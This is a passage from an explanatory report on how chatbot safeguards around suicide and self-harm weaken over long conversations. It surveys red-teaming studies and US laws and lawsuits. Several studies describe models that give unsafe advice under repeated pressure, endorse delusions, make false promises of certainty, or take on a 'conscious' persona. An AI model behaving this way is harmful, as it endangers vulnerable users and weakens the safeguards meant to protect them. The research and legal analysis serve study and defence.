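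The transcripts are another limitation. People talk differently to a therapist and to a chatbot, and a statement researchers inserted into someone else's session may not fit what came before. Five psychotherapy transcripts also can't represent the range of what people discuss with ChatGPT over several months.

### A user who never gives up

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured the safety of replies in conversations much longer than most tests use. They tested three openly available models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. Each model talked to a second copy of itself, instructed to play a user who keeps pursuing a single harmful aim. The aim was to obtain either specialized medical advice that should come from a clinician or dangerous information about weapons. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier made by Meta, labelled every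 reply safe or unsafe.

In the short version, both sides wrote two alternatives for every message, producing a tree of 2,048 possible conversations. The researchers scored every reply in the tree and repeated this with ten random starting points. Such a tree quickly becomes too big to compute, so for the long version they followed 2,500 single conversations for each combination of model and aim. Each conversation had 101 messages, 51 of them written by the model being tested.

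| Model and aim | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Late replies were far more likely to be unsafe than early ones, so *p* rose, but mostly within the first six replies. Llama's safe rate on the medical aim fell by 57 points between the first reply and the sixth, then by 21 points over the next 45 replies. A six-turn test would have revealed most of this weakness.

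The figures also don't show that a model becomes more likely to give an unsafe reply after fifty safe ones. The researchers let conversations continue after an unsafe reply, and the replies that follow may well be unsafe too. If so, the share of unsafe replies rises as conversations go on, even when the risk of a first unsafe reply is constant.

The risk of a first unsafe reply seems to have fallen as conversations went on. On the weapons aim, 61% of Llama's sixth replies were safe. If conversations had kept going wrong at that pace and never recovered, fewer than 1% would have been safe by the 51st reply, but 44% were. Either conversations that stayed safe through the first few turns were less likely to fail later, or many of the failed ones recovered. If most failures start in the early turns, guardrails that block the first unsafe reply could prevent many of the later ones.

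Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages to check whether the user had become more aggressive. Over time these messages became safer on average, while the model's replies kept getting worse. The researchers are cautious about this result, because a message that looks harmless by itself can still pursue the original aim. They also say they haven't shown that length alone is the cause, since the number of turns, the user's requests and the model's earlier replies all accumulate together.

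Neither aim concerned self-harm, and the experiment left out the guardrails that an app like ChatGPT adds to its model. No human checked the classifier's labels. The user was also designed to be relentless. A suicidal person may ask for the same thing many times, but would usually talk about other things as well.

### Risk that emerges over five messages

People often reveal suicidal thoughts gradually, so a chatbot has to connect what they write now with what they wrote earlier. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether consumer chatbots do this. In eight of their scripts, a fictional user begins with general distress and is at acute risk of suicide by the fifth message. In four others, the user becomes very distressed but never suicidal. Three experts decided in advance the latest acceptable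 point for a chatbot to direct each suicidal user to suitable real-world help.

The researchers ran the scripts in July and August 2026 on ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. They presented the messages in three ways and counted how often the chatbot gave suitable advice in time. Two trained raters scored all 540 replies without knowing which chatbot had written each one, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements.

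| How the chatbot received the messages | Suitable help in time |
|---|---|
| Each message alone, in a new chat | 10 of 24 |
| All messages so far in one prompt, in a new chat | 21 of 24 |
| One at a time, in an ordinary continuing chat | 12 of 24 |

In an ordinary chat, then, the chatbots did hardly better with the earlier messages than without them. The delay appeared by the third message of each script, which contained the first clinically meaningful warning sign. By that point, the chatbots had given suitable advice in 11 of 24 cases when they saw everything in one prompt, but in only one of 24 in an ordinary chat.

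Results varied widely between products around this average. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, handled one more of the eight suicidal scripts in an ordinary chat than when the whole script was in one prompt. Gemini handled three fewer and Doubao seven fewer. With only eight scripts per chatbot, a difference of one is not meaningful and a difference of three could be chance, but Doubao's drop of seven is hard to explain by chance.

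This study's conversations lasted only five turns, so it can't show what happens after a hundred. The prompt that collected all the messages also told the chatbot to consider all the information provided. The chatbot may have done better because of that instruction, or because the messages appeared together, without its own replies in between. Kalinich and colleagues also found that repeating instructions helped. In both studies, the models could evidently make better use of the information than they did by default.

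A company could use this by periodically gathering what a user has disclosed and having a model assess it from scratch. OpenAI's safety summaries do something similar between chats. But the single prompt also led to slightly more false alarms. With it, 13 of the 60 replies to users who were distressed but not suicidal mentioned a possible risk of suicide or self-harm, compared with 11 in ordinary chats and seven when the chatbot saw each message alone.

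### Promises a chatbot can't keep

A comforting reply can do harm without containing anything a filter would block. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for replies that overstep the limits a clinician would observe. For example, the chatbot might promise that someone will definitely be fine, act as a therapist, or present itself as the user's main source of support. The researchers also counted replies that endorsed harmful beliefs, condoned self-harm or gave direct medical advice.

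OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simulated 50 patients, each of whom talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 also judged the replies against criteria in each patient's profile, and ended a conversation as soon as it found a breach. In one version, the patients moved from everyday worries to more difficult demands in a planned order. In the other, they adapted each message to the previous reply and tried to exploit any weakness in it.

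The models overstepped in 87.3% of the planned conversations and about 88% of the adaptive ones. When they did, they first overstepped at turn 9.21 on average in the planned conversations and at turn 4.64 in the adaptive ones.

These averages give a rough check on whether the risk rose. If the risk had been the same in every turn, a model that failed in about 87% of conversations within 20 turns would have had its first breach around turn 7 on average. Breaches came later than that in the planned version, so the first few turns were safer than the rest. They came earlier in the adaptive version, so the risk was highest near the start. The models were the same in both versions but the patient behaved differently, and this evidently mattered more than the turn number. The planned patients started with small talk and became more demanding, so one would expect the failure rate to rise even if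 the models never weakened.

About half of the breaches were unjustified promises of certainty, and relatively few involved self-harm. Such promises are much less serious than helping with self-harm, but not trivial. Someone with panic disorder or obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel better for an hour after hearing that nothing bad can happen, and then need to hear it again. For patients with delusions or paranoia, adaptive pressure raised the rate at which models endorsed harmful beliefs to as much as 100%.

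The simulated patients were instructed to push, so the 87% figure can't be applied to ordinary users. The same model also wrote the patients, steered them and judged the answers, which is risky because it may have the same blind spots in all three jobs. The researchers did review the conversations of 20 randomly chosen patients by hand. They also found more breaches in Chinese than in English, so a guardrail that passes tests in English may be weaker in other languages.

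A chatbot can also withdraw from the user over a conversation. The model that Judd and colleagues tested became less likely to invite further conversation as people disclosed more risk factors. A benchmark that counts only forbidden content would not register this as a failure.

### Follow-up questions in medicine

Studies of other medical topics have also found that replies get worse after the first turn. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, wrote 500 three-turn scenarios in which a user describes a serious condition, such as a badly infected wound, says they plan to treat it themselves, and asks about medication. In the second and third messages, the user pursues the same aim with different questions. Two physicians reviewed the scenarios, and all eight models received the same user messages.

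The share of replies that gave unsafe guidance rose from 26.4% in the first turn to 63.0% in the second, then fell to 53.1% in the third. Of the 2,915 conversations that began with a fully safe reply, 61.4% later included an unsafe one. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 96.2%.

GPT-4o labelled all 12,000 replies. The two physicians independently labelled a sample of 400 conversations without seeing GPT-4o's labels, which matched their final labels 94.3% of the time.

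The fall from 63.0% to 53.1% fits poorly with the idea that safety steadily declines. Nearly 500 of the conversations that were unsafe at the second turn returned to a safe reply at the third. The question was mainly what changed between turns. The first message stated the dangerous plan and asked for help with it, which is fairly easy to recognize, while the later ones required the model to remember the plan. Three turns are also too few to show much about the effect of conversation length. The study does show that a safe first answer is weak evidence that the second will be safe, which matters because many safety tests stop after one answer.

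Jamil and Schmitt ran the models without a system prompt, and their users wanted treatment for infections and similar conditions. The 61.4% therefore does not measure how often chatbots give in to suicidal users.

JMedEthicBench tests medical ethics in Japanese through multi-turn conversations with automatically generated attempts to get round a model's safeguards. It reported in January 2026 that the median safety score across 27 models fell from 9.5 to 5.0 over a conversation. Commercial models mostly held up, while models specialized for medicine were more vulnerable. Because the software was trying to break the safeguards, its attacks may have become more skilful in later turns, so the conversation's length may not explain the whole drop. TAF-MED avoids part of this problem by never adapting its questions to the replies.

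### Where safeguards have held

Some of the most recent results are better for suicide than for other subjects. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* describes tests of eight popular chatbots across 16 conditions, in hundreds of conversations. Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca, who ran the tests, repeatedly tried to get past the safeguards. Most models' safeguards held on suicide and self-harm, where the same researchers had earlier found protection badly lacking.

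The models did much worse on eating disorders, substance use, bipolar disorder and other conditions. Across all the sensitive questions, the latest versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek had failure rates of 81%. Claude did best, and Grok did as well as Claude's Sonnet model. The uneven results suggest that developers can make a guardrail last when they concentrate on a subject, but that the protection doesn't automatically extend to related subjects. Someone who has both suicidal thoughts and an eating disorder may therefore lose that protection, since one conversation can easily move between the two.

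Researchers posed as the users, and the failure rates are for each model as a whole, so they don't show whether guardrails failed more often on a twentieth attempt than on a second. They do show that guardrails don't always fail under repeated pressure. ChatGPT's results in the study by Liu and colleagues suggest the same for gradual disclosure, at least over five turns.

There is much less evidence about real users. Every study above either simulated its users or scripted their messages, apart from the therapy transcripts, which were conversations between people. *Beyond Simulations* examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, the mental health app. In part of that work, an AI judge gave each transcript it read a single verdict on whether it should be flagged for suicide or self-harm risk. Transluce likewise scored each of its simulated conversations as a whole. Scoring a whole conversation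 can't show whether the replies got worse as it went on.

Developers could get better evidence from their own logs by grouping real requests for dangerous information by how far into a conversation they came, then comparing how often the model refused. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because people who are still asking at turn 200 differ from people who ask at turn 2. They could address much of this problem by replaying the same request without the earlier messages, which would show how much those messages had changed the answer.

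Some of the harm wouldn't appear in such a comparison. *It is the journey not the destination*, a viewpoint article, argues that people can deteriorate over days or weeks without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe. They may use it compulsively, lose sleep, withdraw from other people, and pay less and less attention to anything else. A teenager who stays up until four every night talking to a chatbot could receive hundreds of replies that each pass a safety test.

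## Why would a guardrail weaken?

A chatbot's model produces each reply by processing the context, which is one long text containing the conversation so far, the developer's instructions and any saved memories. The model is trained beforehand, and chatting doesn't change it. So if a trained guardrail works on the first message and fails on the two-hundredth, and the company hasn't switched models in between, the cause must be how the model handles a different context.

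There are at least seven explanations for why a guardrail might weaken. They suggest different remedies, few of which researchers have tried on conversations about self-harm.

| Explanation | Remedy it suggests | Tests on suicide or self-harm conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training uses mostly short dialogues | Train on longer ones | No controlled test |
| Early instructions and warnings lose influence | Repeat them | Yes, for detecting suicidal statements |
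| The model imitates its own earlier replies | Review the user's messages without those replies | Partly, but no test isolates the replies |
| The model's persona drifts | Steer its internal activity | Two simulated conversations |
| Repetition makes the model more agreeable | Train or prompt it to hold its position | No direct test |
| Each message looks harmless by itself | Assess the messages together | Yes, over five messages |
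| Memory carries a harmful framing into new chats | Limit or filter memory | No direct test |

### Length or content?

A long conversation contains more text than a short one, and usually different things too. A few experiments try to separate these.

*The Personalization Trap* (2025) tested GPT-OSS 20B and Claude 3.5 Haiku on 780 questions about people's emotions. Both models did substantially worse when each question was preceded by material from 20 unrelated question-and-answer pairs or 20 unrelated chatbot conversations. The questions were the same, so extra text by itself can impair a model's understanding of emotions. Neither model was a leading one by late 2026, and the questions didn't concern anyone at risk.

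In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) varied the content of a conversation while keeping its length constant. They paused long programming sessions at various points and asked a copy of the model unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. They then asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length. After the filler, a model would typically say it had no preferences, as its developer had trained it to, but after a real session it might answer "Python". On a scale of 0 to 3 for how assistant-like the replies were, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler.

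This gap often appeared by the first measurement and did not grow steadily. Shuffled sessions and unrelated real sessions had a similar effect, so the kind of content mattered more than the particular history. A favourite programming language is not a safety matter, but some models also became worse at following formatting instructions.

Moore and colleagues tested the effect of context length using real chats from people who said chatbots had harmed them. When they gave GPT-5.4 an additional 350 earlier messages, its rate of failing to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. After accounting for how often earlier replies had shown the same behaviour, they estimated that each extra 100 messages made replies that discouraged harm about 4 percentage points less common and delusional replies about 4 points more common. They detected no change in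 how often replies actively helped with harm.

The extra messages were full of delusional talk, so length and delusional content increased together. The higher figure also covers only conversations with 350 earlier messages available, which may have been harder cases to begin with.

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that the length of a chat alone doesn't explain why a guardrail weakens. A researcher played Lee, a depressed user who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation, in a 116-turn chat with an earlier version of GPT-5. The team then gave five models either none of this chat, the first 50 turns or all of it, followed by 12 worrying messages, including one about stopping psychiatric medication. Human raters scored the replies for risk from 0 to 3.

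GPT-4o's average risk score rose from 0.77 with no history to 1.50 with half the history and 2.12 with all of it. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant showed more safety behaviours, such as questioning the delusion and referring Lee to other people, when given more of the history. The researchers collected only one reply per combination, and the history grew more extreme as it grew longer. But every model received the same text, so its length can't explain why the models changed in opposite directions.

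These experiments suggest that a conversation's content and the model's training matter more than the conversation's length. Kalinich and colleagues also found that the content of a conversation explained changes in how well models detected suicidal statements. Extra text may do some harm by itself, but evidently not enough to make a well-trained model unsafe.

### Short training dialogues

If most of a model's safety examples are two or three messages long, it learns to be careful in text that looks like the start of a chat. Little in its training resembles message 200, so this caution may not carry over. *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models* (2025) argues along these lines and points out that long training examples require high-quality data and a lot of computing power. They also take more of people's time, since a clinician can judge a single reply in a minute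 or two but might need hours to read a conversation like the ones in the lawsuits.

A company could test this explanation by training two copies of a model on the same amount of text about self-harm, one on short dialogues and one on long ones, and comparing their responses late in a conversation. No company appears to have published such a comparison. OpenAI's May 2026 gains in long conversations came partly from new training, but the company didn't say whether it used longer dialogues.

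Longer training dialogues might only delay the problem. In 2024, Cem Anil and colleagues at Anthropic studied how models copy harmful behaviour from examples in their context. Further safety training increased the number of examples needed, but a long enough context still produced the behaviour. Their contexts were artificial, and a model trained on realistic long conversations might do better. But such training could also teach a model to treat every long emotional conversation as a crisis.

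### Instructions that lose influence

A language model weighs the earlier parts of the context against one another as it produces each word, a process called attention. A 500-word instruction makes up half of a 1,000-word context but only 1% of a 50,000-word one, where the model weighs it against much more text. This share is only a rough guide to the instruction's influence, because models can learn to give instructions extra weight. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which models strayed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

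Repeating a chatbot's instructions helps it detect suicidal statements, as we would expect if guardrails weaken because the instructions fade. But Kalinich and colleagues found that repetition recovered much less of the lost performance after adversarial text than in therapy transcripts, so something besides fading must also weaken guardrails when earlier text works against the instructions.

In the programming sessions, Ding and colleagues inserted one short exchange that restated the model's role and showed it the expected style of answer. This restored the usual behaviour in nearly all the models they measured. Placebo exchanges suggested that much of the benefit came from the interruption itself, so the recovery doesn't prove that the wording of a reminder matters.

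A user's early disclosure may also lose influence over the chatbot's replies. Someone might mention a past suicide attempt in message 40 and write something ambiguous in message 300. Kalinich's team put the suicidal statement at the end of the text, so their results don't cover this case. Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they’ve stopped making sense* mentions a 2023 Stanford study in which models were bad at recalling facts from the middle of a conversation. Repeating the developer's rules would do little about this problem, so a useful reminder would include what the user has disclosed.

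*AI Psychosis* (2026) tested a crude intervention with simulated users. Before each reply, the researchers gave the model a score for how much delusion-related language the user's latest message contained. Users with a history of such language used more of it as the conversation went on, but the increase was smaller when the model received the scores.

Reminders need only a little extra text, and Anthropic already uses them. The instructions it published for Claude Opus 4.5 mention a "long conversation reminder" that the company can add to the end of a user's message. The likely drawback is that a model repeatedly warned about suicide may keep bringing it up after the user has changed the subject.

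### Imitating earlier replies

Language models continue patterns in their context, which includes their own earlier replies. One reply that flatters a user or plays along with a delusion makes a second more likely. The chatbot in Lee's conversation had taken the name Anima and claimed to be conscious. GPT-4o told Lee that it had no consciousness or emotions when it lacked that history, but when given the full conversation it adopted the Anima persona and called itself "an emergent mind". A different model had written all of Anima's lines in that conversation.

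But models don't have to continue the pattern. The safer models in the study by Nicholls and colleagues also had these lines in their history as their own replies, and they often took responsibility for them before changing course. The researchers suggest that this could keep a user from feeling betrayed by the change. A developer could train for this by giving a model conversations that already contain bad replies and rewarding it for admitting the mistake.

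Lee's own messages could also have influenced GPT-4o. To isolate imitation, researchers would have to keep the user's messages the same and rewrite only the chatbot's replies, which none of these studies did. *SafeMT* (Zhu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns, built around the same harmful requests, each paired with an image. The models gave more unsafe answers as the dialogues grew longer, but the effect of length is hard to separate from imitation. The researchers had rewritten dialogues in which the assistant refused, so the longer dialogues may have contained more examples of an assistant going along with the user, and the models may have copied them.

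### The assistant axis

A language model can imitate many of the characters in its training text. Developers train it to play one in particular, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three openly available models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic.

A model's internal activity at any moment is a long list of numbers, called activations. The team recorded activations while each model played up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a consultant, and while it answered as itself. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the assistant, which gave a direction called the assistant axis. A model's position along this axis shows how assistant-like its current activity is.

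In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing. They moved away from it in philosophical conversations about AI and in therapy-like conversations, where a user's emotional disclosures could cause the shift. This would help explain why a chatbot that is reliable with homework becomes less reliable with a distressed teenager.

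The word "drift" may be misleading, though. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it moved from the previous reply. So the model was mostly reacting to what the user had just written, and practical questions could bring it back toward the assistant end. A model can also leave the assistant character for a harmless one. Distance from the assistant end had a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 with harmful replies on the next turn, which accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness.

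The researchers' remedy, activation capping, stops the model from moving too far away:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the assistant axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the model's position along that axis, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. Suppose *v* has length 1 and *τ* is 5. If the model is at 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the model is at 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2 units along the axis, raising the position to 5.

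Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama on a set of 1,100 adversarial prompts. It did not lower overall performance on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers picked the best of many settings using these same kinds of tests, so the gain could be somewhat smaller elsewhere.

The evidence on suicide consists of two simulated conversations. In one, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. In the other, Qwen promised to be an isolated user's constant companion and missed a possible allusion to suicide. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Llama recognized serious distress and both models encouraged contact with other people. Lu and colleagues don't claim that the capped replies were the best possible, and two chosen examples can't show how often capping would help.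 The researchers also didn't ask distressed people whether a capped model seemed colder. Capping requires access to a model's internal activity, so a business that only sends messages to another company's model can't use it.

### Agreeing after enough repetition

Models trained on users' approval learn that people like agreement, and a user who repeats a view signals that disagreement is unwelcome. A chatbot might gently question "everyone would be better off without me" the first time a user says it but, by the tenth, offer only sympathy that accepts the belief. This danger is plausible, but no study described here tested whether a model gives in when a user repeats a hopeless belief.

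Evidence from other subjects shows that pressure can make a model change its position. In 2025, Jiseung Hong and colleagues had users pressure models over several turns and recorded how soon the models did so. Telling the model to answer from a third person's perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in debates, so a fairly small change to the instructions can help.

Moore and colleagues studied real chats with troubled users and detected no effect of additional messages on sycophancy. But their sycophancy category mostly covers flattery, such as telling users that their ideas have grand significance, and a model can accept a false premise without praising the user. Nicholls and colleagues found that praise did not consistently accompany risky replies. Developers who measure only flattery could therefore miss replies that accept a false premise, which is the more dangerous kind of agreement.

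Training a model to disagree more can make it disagree too much. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 corrected course more often than Opus 4.5 in the sycophancy tests described earlier, but it sometimes pushed back so much that the company thought users would find it excessive. With a suicidal user, too much pushback could turn into an argument about the user's worth, which therapists try to avoid.

### Harmless messages that add up

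A user may mention insomnia in one message, losing touch with friends in another and feeling like a burden in a third. A filter that scores each message separately might pass all three. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that all the companies it discusses have at least this kind of filter. Such a filter can work as well at message 200 as at message 1 and still miss the risk, because no single message contains it.

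Models also do worse at ordinary tasks when information is spread over several messages. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues split the instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces and gave them to models over several turns. Performance fell by an average of 39%. When the models received the same pieces together in one message, they did almost as well as with the original instructions.

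Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with suicide risk. Chatbots gave timely help much more often when a user's messages were gathered into one prompt than when they came in an ordinary chat. With the single prompt, the chatbots also asked directly about suicidal thoughts or safety in 35 of the 48 replies where such a question was needed, compared with 27 in the ordinary chat. These differences appeared within five messages, so a very long context can't explain them.

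Fresh-context review, the periodic reassessment suggested earlier, therefore has the best direct evidence of the remedies. If the reviewing model receives only the user's messages, the review should also help with imitation, because there are no earlier replies to copy. However, ChatGPT did no better with the gathered messages, so the benefit depends on the product.

The measured increase in false alarms was small. For users who were distressed but not suicidal, 7 of 60 replies to the gathered messages recommended the most urgent crisis response, compared with 6 in ordinary chats and 3 when the chatbot saw each message alone. Reviews also take extra computing, though a company could limit this by running one every ten messages.

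The reviewer can have trouble with long texts too. According to Straight Arrow, Anthropic's researchers found in May 2026 that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions up to 30 times more often near the end of a long interaction. For months of chat, the reviewer would probably need extracts, which could leave out the important message. Zhu and colleagues built a small reviewer that identifies the user's likely aim and adds the relevant safety rules to the main model's instructions. It reduced unsafe answers in several open models more than existing filters did, but the dialogues it reviewed had at most eight turns.

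### Memory and starting again

A new chat starts without the old replies or the persona the model had adopted, unless memory restores them. If ChatGPT has saved to memory that a user is "the only one who sees the simulation", every new conversation may start from that premise.

In 2025, Shomik Jain and colleagues tested how memory affects chatbots' agreement with users, using two weeks of real chats from 38 people. Stored user profiles increased agreement the most, including by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even invented context unrelated to the user made some models more agreeable. The study did not concern self-harm, and Moore and colleagues left memory out of their tests.

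Some companies shorten a long context by summarising it automatically. Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, told Straight Arrow that a summary might preserve odd behaviour, especially in relation to how users like to be treated. In the programming sessions that Ding and colleagues studied, such summaries neither reliably removed the change in persona nor made it worse.

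A company could switch off memory for vulnerable users or limit how long a chat can last. A fresh chat should undo faded instructions, imitation and a changed persona, but no published trial has measured whether length limits make chatbots safer for suicidal users. Michal Luria, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, recommends a gentler approach, with chatbots offering natural places to pause or stop instead of ending every reply with another suggestion.

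Starting a new chat also discards the evidence in earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant responded more safely to Lee with 116 turns of history than with none. In the study by Liu and colleagues, chatbots that saw each message alone did worst. A blanket limit on conversation length or memory could therefore make the best models less safe.

Ideally, a chatbot would keep the facts about a user's risk and discard its own persona and the user's theories, but these can be hard to separate. ChatGPT's memory had allegedly recorded that Adam Raine called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". That is a warning sign that he was relying on a chatbot instead of people, but a model using the note to personalize replies may treat it as a description of the role it should play.

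## What do laws and courts require?

American state laws on chatbots and suicide do little about long conversations. California and New York mainly require a crisis protocol and a referral to a helpline for suicidal users. Both also require periodic reminders to some users that the chatbot isn't human, but neither requires a company to repeat the model's instructions or run a fresh-context review. Courts could require more, because plaintiffs want them to treat a chatbot that fails a vulnerable user as a defective product. By early December 2026, no such case appears to have reached a verdict.

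### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) (SB 243) took effect in January 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", meaning AI systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Bots used only for customer service, productivity and similar purposes are exempt. The definition depends on what the chatbot can do, regardless of how the company markets it. ChatGPT probably qualifies, because it remembers its users and some of them confide in it for months. OpenAI could dispute that, and no court seems to have ruled on it.

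The company must maintain a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must publish details of it. At a minimum, the company must show users who express suicidal thoughts a notice referring them to a crisis service. The legislature left the rest to the companies, so a filter and a notice might be enough to comply, though research on crisis lines suggests that many users will ignore the notice.

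The wording also favours refusal. The California Legislature's summary of an earlier version describes a protocol for "addressing" a user's suicidal thoughts, whereas the final text is about preventing content. From July 2027, companies must also report their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation or actions". Read literally, that would include asking a user directly about suicidal thoughts, as clinicians do. The legislators presumably had harmful responses in mind, but cautious company lawyers may still prefer a scripted response.

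The law's only rule about long conversations applies when the company knows that a user is a minor. At least every three hours during a "continuing" interaction, the company must remind the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law doesn't define "continuing", so it is unclear whether several chats in one evening count as one interaction. If they do, a break reminder timed by the length of a single chat, as ChatGPT's appears to be, may not comply.

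The annual reports will be hard to interpret because companies must report how many crisis referrals they issued but not how many users were at risk. In the earlier invented example of classifier thresholds, the same 100,000 people would produce 1,141 referral notices at the low threshold and 70 at the high one. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the bill would have made companies track how often suicidal thoughts came up, including when the chatbot had prompted them, and undergo regular outside audits. Legislators replaced the audits with self-reporting, and some of the bill's supporters withdrew their support.

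Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Courts will have to decide what counts as a violation. The law forbids running a chatbot without a protocol, so a company whose protocol failed once could argue that it had not violated the law. But SB 243 leaves every other legal duty in place, so complying with it is not by itself a defence to an ordinary negligence claim.

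### New York and narrower state laws

New York's companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect in November 2025, two months before California's. As enacted, it defines a companion more narrowly than California's law does. The system must be *designed* to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. Character.AI's characters easily fit this definition. OpenAI would have a better argument in New York than in California that the law doesn't cover ChatGPT.

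Utah and Illinois passed laws in 2025 that deal with AI therapy.

| Law | Products covered | Crisis protocol | Long use | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Prevent self-harm content; refer users to crisis services | Break reminder every three hours, for known minors | Lawsuits by injured people |
| New York | Systems designed to simulate a relationship | Reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation; refer users to crisis services | Reminder every three hours that the user isn't talking to a human | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
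| Utah | Chatbots that people would take for a therapist | None required, but a written safety policy can help a company's defence | Fresh disclosure that it is AI after seven days away | State consumer agency; up to $2,500 per violation |
| Illinois | AI used for therapy | None; AI may not conduct therapy | None | State licensing department; up to $10,000 per violation |

None of these laws specifies how a chatbot should handle a delusion. California and New York specifically address only one false belief, that the chatbot is a person. Stein-Erik Soelberg knew he was talking to an AI, and neither law would have required ChatGPT to question what it allegedly told him about his mother's printer.

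The two laws would do more for the user who says in April that they will end their life after a wedding in September. This user would get a crisis-line notice, because neither law makes the referral depend on how soon the danger is or lets the user opt out. The company largely decides what the chatbot should do over the following five months.

### Applying product law to a chatbot

Most plaintiffs rely on much older law. In a design defect claim, they argue that the product was dangerous as designed, even if the company was careful. California courts use two tests. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Lawyers for Soelberg's estate, which is suing OpenAI separately from his mother's estate, use this test to argue that a reasonable consumer wouldn't expect a chatbot to validate paranoid delusions and put relatives in danger, according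 to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

The other test weighs the design's risks against its benefits, including whether a safer alternative was feasible and what it would have cost. Once the plaintiffs show that the design caused the harm, the company has to justify the design. Both sides could use the research in earlier sections to persuade a jury. Plaintiffs could point out that o4-mini broke OpenAI's rules on self-harm instructions far less often than GPT-4o in the same evaluation. If they argued that the chatbot should be required to correct false premises, OpenAI could cite Wang and colleagues' finding that a model told to look for false premises also rejects many true ones.

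Both tests apply only to products, and OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is one. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company made this argument in three suits over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The leading contrary decision came in a suit that Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Florida federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the Character.AI app as a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it.

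The line between a product's design and the ideas it expresses is hard to draw for a chatbot. A missing age check is plainly a feature of the app. A reply telling a man that he has survived ten assassination attempts looks like an idea, but if the company's training rewarded agreement, the reply also results from a design choice. Much of the litigation will probably depend on whether courts treat such replies as ideas or as products of design.

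Failure to warn is a separate claim that the company knew or should have known of a danger and didn't tell people. That danger has to match the harm that occurred. In the case brought by Soelberg's estate, Judge Richard Seeborg noted that OpenAI may have known different things about the risk of self-harm and the risk of harm to others. OpenAI didn't publicly admit that safeguards can degrade in long conversations until more than four months after Adam Raine died, so his parents need evidence of what it knew before his death. An on-screen warning would not have helped Suzanne Adams, because she wasn't the one using ChatGPT.

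In a negligence claim, plaintiffs must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Showing that it broke a law meant to prevent that kind of harm can help prove this, an argument called negligence per se. Of the eight suits that lawyers first asked to have coordinated in California, four use this argument, according to the lawyers' own tally in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Their memorandum cites the state's criminal laws on involuntary manslaughter and on assisting suicide, the second of which applies to someone who "deliberately" aids, advises or encourages a suicide. A language model can't be charged with a crime, so the plaintiffs would have to show that the people who ran OpenAI acted deliberately. SB 243 offers an easier route for deaths since January 2026, because a company could breach it without intending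 harm.

### Who or what caused the death

A plaintiff in California usually has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, though it needn't be the only factor. Someone who was already suicidal can therefore still have a claim, but the defence can argue that their history explains the harm, and no one can test what would have happened without the chatbot.

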